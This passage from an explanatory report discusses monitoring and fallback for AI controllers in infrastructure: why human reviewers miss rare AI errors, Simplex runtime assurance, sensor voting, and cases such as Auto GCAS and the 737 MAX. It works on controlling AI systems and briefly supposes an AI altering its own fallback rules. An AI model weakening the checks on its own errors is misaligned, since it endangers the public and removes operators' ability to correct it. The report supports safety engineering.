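People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated baggage. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the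 time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that rarity alone can raise miss rates for targets from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. The main reason is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, although they can still tell targets from other items. They may also stop searching sooner. The paper cites earlier studies that found similar patterns in radiologists, airport screeners and novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, after testing 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 percent of searches.

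At a threshold of 2.33, the chlorine monitor flags about 250 of the 263 harmful recommendations the AI makes in a year. If the reviewer missed 30 percent of those, the works would release 75 harmful doses, nearly six times the 13 the monitor misses. Improving the reviews would then prevent more harm than improving the monitor.

The 30 percent figure comes from visual searches, and a reviewer who always tests a water sample should do much better. But a reviewer who can choose whether to test may stop doing so after twenty false alarms in a row. Flagging still helps, because about one in 22 flagged recommendations is harmful, compared with about one in 40,000 unflagged ones. A reviewer checking unflagged recommendations at random would have even less reason to expect an error.

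Feedback can make reviewers more reluctant to report rare errors. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which novices and experts looked for abnormal blood cells. When these cells were rare, participants were more reluctant to report them if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without this feedback, rarity had no significant effect on their decisions. Reviewers at the works would get such feedback from hand tests, most of which would show that the AI had been right. The works cannot withhold those results, because staff need them to set the dose.

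### Loss of skill

A reviewer also needs to know what the right answer looks like, and automation reduces the practice that maintains this knowledge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has only watched the automation for a long time may control the plant like a beginner, overshooting and correcting repeatedly instead of making a few smooth adjustments. The expert usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than normal.

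People who monitor a plant instead of operating it get worse at diagnosing faults too. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. To diagnose a fault, they also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the plant was doing. A reviewer who receives a flag in the middle of the night may have to decide without this knowledge.

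Watching the automation does not replace this practice. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Having operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and does not measure how quickly skills fade. She also describes a problem that practice cannot fix. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its staff may have no sound basis for judging those decisions, and Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task". A reviewer at the chlorine works can avoid part of the problem by testing the water, which shows whether the chlorine level is safe without repeating the AI's calculation.

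### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

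On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the studies shows this contrast in two tasks where the AI was equally accurate.

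| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer of flagged results would. However, the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers, and the results varied widely between experiments.

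Accuracy can also be the wrong measure for a safety review. Suppose a reviewer sees about 15 flagged chlorine doses a day and judges 90 percent correctly, among both harmful and correct doses. The reviewer would reject 1.4 correct doses and accept 0.07 harmful ones a day, or about 1.5 mistakes. Accepting every flagged dose would produce only 0.68 mistakes a day, but all of them would be harmful doses. The review therefore lowers accuracy but stops nine-tenths of the harmful doses, while needlessly holding some correct ones.

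The meta-analysis supports giving reviewers information that the AI lacks, such as a water sample, because it can help them judge that case better than the AI does.

### Explanations and trust

Designers often add explanations or confidence scores to help people decide when to trust an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The nine studies in the 2025 survey that found automation bias came from research on explainable AI, so explanations do not reliably prevent it. According to slides published by NASA, however, highly automated systems cause greater problems when they fail, and making the automation more transparent can reduce those problems by helping people understand the situation.

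Explanations can also make reviewers trust the AI more even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. Suppose reviewers accept 80 percent of correct recommendations and 40 percent of wrong ones without explanations, and 90 percent and 50 percent with them. If half the recommendations in an experiment were correct, reviewers would make the right decision 70 percent of the time either way. The next table applies these invented rates to 2,000 flags at the chlorine works, 90 of them on harmful doses, and adds a case in which explanations help reviewers tell good advice from bad.

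| Effect of explanations | Correct doses accepted | Harmful doses accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 80% | 36 of 90 | 79% |
| Reviewers become more trusting | 90% | 45 of 90 | 88% |
| Reviewers become more discerning | 90% | 18 of 90 | 90% |

If the works measured only the share of correct decisions, explanations that made its staff more trusting would look like a success, even though staff would accept a quarter more harmful doses. A fair test has to measure staff responses to correct and wrong advice separately.

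An accurate explanation can also support a wrong dose. If a dirty probe made the chlorine reading fall from 1.0 to 0.5, the AI could truthfully explain that it raised the dose because the reading fell, and a trusting reviewer would find that convincing. The explanation, or a SHAP ranking that puts the probe first, would help only if it led the reviewer to check the probe.

### Evidence for the remedies

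One remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and rarely gave in to wrong advice, though their expertise may also explain this. But they also often kept a wrong first judgement when the AI was right. At the chlorine works, the reviewer could calculate a dose from the readings before the screen showed the AI's recommendation. If the two differed, a hand test could settle the matter, so that neither was accepted by default.

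Adding a second person has produced mixed results. In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student had to solve multiplication problems as well as help watch the same screen, so the experiment did not test two separate reviews. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), some studies of visual searches for rare targets found that a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and others did not.

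A second reviewer helps more when the two make different mistakes, as is also true of two language models. If each reviewer misses 30 percent of harmful doses, together they will miss 9 percent if their errors are independent, but 30 percent if they always miss the same ones. The reviewers should therefore record their decisions separately and preferably use different evidence.

Skitka also tested training and reminders on the same students. Those who learned that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, compared with 3.31 for those who learned that they must check, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Students who learned about automation bias itself followed 2.59, a significant reduction, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction made no difference.

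The AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls this requirement a vague recognition of human fallibility. Awareness of the bias reduced one kind of error in Skitka's students, but they still followed more than 40 percent of the wrong instructions.

There is better evidence that planted test cases help reviewers catch rare errors. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search screens of 12 letters for a T, which appeared on 10 percent of 250 screens. In another round, they added 50 test screens and gave the students feedback on those screens only. The students then found more of the real targets, with hardly any false alarms. It made no difference whether the test screens came in one batch or were spread through the session. Further experiments suggested that the tests worked because they made targets seem more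 common, and that they helped only with targets resembling the planted ones.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested several remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than a second reader.

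When Becker's team spread the tests through the session, they raised the share of screens with a target from 10 to 25 percent. To make a quarter of its flags harmful, the chlorine works would have to plant about four harmful doses a day. At ten minutes per review, these would add about 40 minutes of work a day. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust it. Airports avoid this by telling screeners right afterwards that a threat image was a test, and the works could do the same with its planted doses.

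Regular manual practice addresses both fading skill and poor monitoring. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the benefit of periodically returning control to the operator as empirically well understood. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. At the chlorine works, operators could calculate the dose themselves for part of each shift, with the AI's answer hidden until they finish.

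The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks suggests that reviewers should have time set aside for flags. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among the pathologists, but there were few cases to compare, and the researchers suspected that the pressure made the errors more serious. None of this establishes a safe number of reviews per shift. Rao and colleagues list reducing the burden on users among the open questions in AI monitoring.

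Simply slowing reviewers down is less promising. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before each answer did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, but Caruso and colleagues cite another in which a delay reduced the change in people's decisions.

The effort that each decision requires may matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. A review screen can create the same problem if accepting a dose takes one click but rejecting it means phoning a technician and waiting for a hand test. The works could remove this difference by requiring the hand test before either decision, which would mean about 15 tests a day.

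## Automatic fallback when there is no time for review

Even a reviewer who never makes a mistake cannot help if the harm happens before the decision. Review before action works only when:

detection time + review time + response time < time until harm

The time available for review is counted from when the error takes effect, not from when the monitor flags it. Suppose chlorinated water spends two hours in a storage tank before it reaches the first customer. If the monitor takes one minute to flag a wrong dose, the review takes ten and diverting the water takes another ten, the whole response takes 21 minutes, well within the two hours. If the monitor missed the error and the works relied on a hand test every four hours, detection alone could take more than two hours.

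Power grids usually allow far less time for review. Their frequency falls when generation drops below demand, and a large fall can damage equipment or black out the system. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London, and a gas-fired power station and an offshore wind farm suddenly lost output. Britain's grid frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell to 49.1 in about 25 seconds. About 76 seconds after the strike, it reached 48.8, and relays automatically cut off about a million customers to protect the rest.

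| Event | Typical time available | What can respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chlorine dose | Many minutes, sometimes hours | A person, while the works holds a safe dose |
| Sudden loss of large power stations | Seconds to about a minute | Automatic controls |
| Short circuit on a high-voltage line | About 100 milliseconds | A protective relay and a circuit breaker |

CISA warns that AI may itself be too slow to meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, especially when it is used for control. A fallback for the fastest events therefore has to be simple as well as automatic.

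### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a standard way to use a capable controller, such as an AI, that engineers cannot fully verify. It adds a simpler controller that they have verified and a decision module that switches between the two.

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state of the plant after that action.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the plant safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
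4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.
5. The AI gets control back only when the plant meets a release condition.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not have to do everything the AI does. The controller can waste energy or run the plant slowly, as long as it keeps the plant safe.

The third step depends on the difference between a state that is safe now and one that will stay safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the crash. The decision module must switch while recovery is still possible, so its rule is:

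use the AI's action u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise use the simple controller

Here x is the current state of the plant, and F(x, u) is the predicted state after the action. R is the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on.

Suppose an AI controls the inlet valve of the 50-square-metre tank from the earlier example. The tank overflows when the water reaches 400 centimetres. The fallback is to close the valve, which takes two minutes. At worst, water enters at 5 cubic metres a minute while nothing flows out, so the level rises by 10 centimetres a minute.

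- While the valve closes, the inflow falls steadily to zero, and the level rises by another 10 centimetres. The recoverable region therefore ends at 390.
- The decision module checks the level once a minute, and the water could rise 10 centimetres between checks. This lowers the limit to 380.
- The gauge may read half a centimetre too low, so the module must switch when the reading passes 379.5.

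*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same method of shrinking the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one time step. If the switch happened at 395 centimetres, the water would still be below the tank's limit but could overflow before the valve closed.

If the valve in this example stayed open for ten minutes while an expert decided, the limit would have to fall by another metre, to 279.5 centimetres, and the works would lose the use of 50 cubic metres of storage.

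Closing the valve prevents an overflow, but the tank will eventually run empty. If customers draw 90 cubic metres an hour, a level of 380 centimetres will fall to zero in about two hours. During that time an expert can find the cause and decide how to refill the tank.

### Limits of the guarantee

A Simplex system needs an accurate map of the recoverable region. A map that is too generous makes the system switch to the simple controller too late, while one that is too cautious makes it switch when the AI could safely have continued. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how designers trade accuracy against computing time. Formulas worked out in advance are quick to check but can be overcautious. Other designs verify each command while the system runs, and some return to a stored safe plan if the calculation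 takes too long.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a test on a wheeled robot that showed a drawback of caution. The design kept the robot, which had a learned controller, within 0.9 metres of its planned path. On one path, the robot drove almost as fast as it did under the learned controller alone. On a square path, a simple controller had to take over, and a rule that it stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds kept it in charge for longer than the researchers wanted.

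*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design's guarantee covers only faults in the complex controller, and only while the simple controller and decision module work correctly. Both also need to be independent of the controller they back up. FirstEnergy's backup server lacked this independence in 2003, because it took over the alarm program after it had stalled.

### Voting among sensors

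In the tank example, a gauge stuck at 300 centimetres would defeat the fallback. Hazardous plants often reduce this risk with a safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and valves are separate from the ordinary controls. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit.

Many such systems use two-out-of-three voting. The tank would have three gauges, and the valve would close when any two read too high. Suppose each gauge has a 1 percent chance of missing a dangerous level and a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting one, and the gauges fail independently.

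| Gauges needed to close the valve | Dangerous levels missed | False closures |
|---|---|---|
| The only gauge | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

With two-out-of-three voting, one faulty gauge cannot cause a needless closure or prevent a necessary one. The benefit shrinks if a single cause can make several gauges fail at once (a common-cause failure). If a tenth of each gauge's misses came from something that affected all three, such as ice, the system would miss about 0.12 percent of dangerous levels, four times as many as if the gauges failed independently.

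Voting also requires sensors that measure the hazard itself, such as three chlorine probes that could stop an overdose. Three copies of the AI's dose recommendation would provide no additional protection.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. It checks an unproven function during operation instead of trying to prove beforehand that the function will always work correctly. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets out an architecture for using functions that did not go through traditional aerospace development. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the original version was the first standard of its kind for unmanned aircraft.

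The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, protects aircraft from their human pilots' errors. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment. When that path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

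In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. As Hobbs and colleagues describe, Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

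The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither count includes needless interventions. But incidents like the one in Arizona are strong evidence that automatic action can work when human review would fail.

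The designers ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and it stays inactive during landing, during refuelling, or when a supporting system has failed. The system also waits until very late to begin a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

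This restraint helped win pilots' trust. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Staff at a chlorine works would probably also look for ways around a fallback that kept interrupting normal operation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how automatic action can cause a disaster. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software, not AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

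On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Before the first crash, Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if they disagree substantially. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the sensors show a high angle, and ensures that pilots can overpower it. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which reading is right, so it has to disable MCAS. A third sensor would allow MCAS to keep operating by majority vote.

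MCAS and Auto GCAS both took control of an aircraft without the pilot's approval. The important differences were the evidence each system needed before acting, the checks on its own equipment, and how easily the pilot could stop it. A utility should examine these three points in any fallback, including one without AI.

### Tests with AI controllers on simulated grids

Recent tests of fallback for AI in power grids have used simulations. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) tested a learned controller on a model of a local network with 907 connection points. The controller set the output of generators and batteries and adjusted the voltage equipment. Several neural networks predicted the result of each action, and when they disagreed strongly, a conventional optimisation program took over.

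Zhang set the threshold using critical cases, in which the learned controller had performed much worse than a reference controller. With a threshold that missed 10 percent of these cases, the fallback took over in 75.8 percent of the test episodes and removed 94 percent of the extra penalties for unsafe voltages and overloads in the critical cases. With a looser threshold that missed 20 percent, the fallback took over in 61.5 percent of episodes and removed 88 percent of the penalties.

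The tests focused on unfamiliar conditions, so the fallback should run less often in normal operation. But if it has to run three-quarters of the time in a heatwave or storm, the conventional program is the main controller in those conditions, and the utility should size, staff and test it as such. The simulation worked in hourly steps, so it does not show that such a fallback could respond to a disturbance within seconds.

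The choice of trigger also mattered. Four standard detectors recognised unfamiliar episodes about as well as the disagreement score did, but their scores barely correlated with the extra penalties. Their rank correlations were between 0.04 and 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.46 for the disagreement score. As with the image classifiers that Guérin and colleagues tested, how well a detector recognised unfamiliar data was a poor guide to how well it identified harm.

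*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a simpler fallback. A shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and, if a line would exceed 98 percent of its limit, took no action instead. Malik then disconnected a line on a small grid and measured how many of 200 steps each controller survived.

| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
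|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped, but lines still became overloaded. One likely reason is that blocking a bad action does not relieve an existing overload. The better result in the last row came mostly from a controller that rarely needed the shield. This evidence is weak because the paper still contains drafting notes and because, on a larger grid, the learned controller survived all 200 steps without a shield.

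### When stopping is not safe

Doing nothing or shutting down is a good fallback only if the physical system is safe when idle. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-flight the way a ground vehicle can stop on the road, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path as its fallback. A power grid is more like the aeroplane, because it has to balance supply and demand continuously and each piece of equipment that disconnects shifts its load to others.

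The 2003 blackout shows how protection can spread a failure. At 16:05:57, a line disconnected although it had no short circuit. Its protective relay had treated very high current and low voltage as a fault and opened the breakers, as its settings required. The power moved to other lines already under strain, and similar relay actions then helped spread the blackout.

The grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in a similar way on 28 April 2025. Generators disconnected as the voltage rose. Disconnecting could protect a generator's own equipment, but it pushed the voltage higher still and caused more generators to disconnect. The grid collapsed within about half a minute.

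An AI fallback on a grid should usually keep equipment connected and return it to a conventional controller or a tested fixed setting. Where disconnection is unavoidable, engineers can plan it for the whole system. In Britain in 2019, relays prevented a larger outage by cutting off preselected districts when the grid's frequency fell to a preset level.

### Approval in advance and review afterwards

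Automatic fallback still relies on human judgement, but engineers exercise most of it before an emergency, when they have time to do calculations and run tests to decide what the equipment will do. How much review each use needs depends on how quickly someone or something has to act.

| Kind of action | Example | When people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | Closing the inlet valve before the tank overflows | They approve the rule in advance and review each use afterwards |
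| Temporary hold | Keeping the last safe chlorine dose | They approve the rule in advance and review the case during the hold |
| Discretionary | Changing the dose to save chlorine | They review a flagged change before it takes effect |

The advance approval should cover the trigger, the sensors it relies on, the exact action and its possible side effects. It should also state who can stop the action. An AI should not be able to change any of these, because it could then weaken the protection against its own errors.

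CISA advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance and safety requirements. It recommends that every process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that safety procedures explain how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA gives no numbers, because suitable limits depend on the plant. The chlorine works might leave AI control in any of these cases:

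- A hand test differs from the probe by more than 0.2 milligrams per litre.
- The AI has received no new reading for five minutes.
- The monitor's heartbeat has stopped.
- The AI's recommendations have raised three flags within an hour.

Returning control to the AI needs a separate rule. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which hand control back as soon as the danger passes, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. An unlatched system can switch back and forth rapidly and wear out equipment. Auto GCAS is latched, but only until the aircraft is clear of the ground, because the pilot needs control again quickly. The chlorine works can wait until someone has found the cause, because control doesn't need to be returned quickly there.

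A latch can also cause trouble if nobody has planned how to release it. During the British disturbance in 2019, dozens of trains around London shut down automatically when the frequency fell. Many could not restart until a technician arrived, and passengers waited for hours after the grid had recovered.

The review afterwards should establish whether the danger was real, whether the fallback worked as planned and whether it caused harm elsewhere. Engineers can then correct a bad rule before it is used again. After the 2003 blackout, North American grid companies had to check for relay settings that could make a relay trip under heavy load as if there were a short circuit. No operator could have overruled those relays in the fraction of a second they took to act, but engineers could change the settings afterwards.
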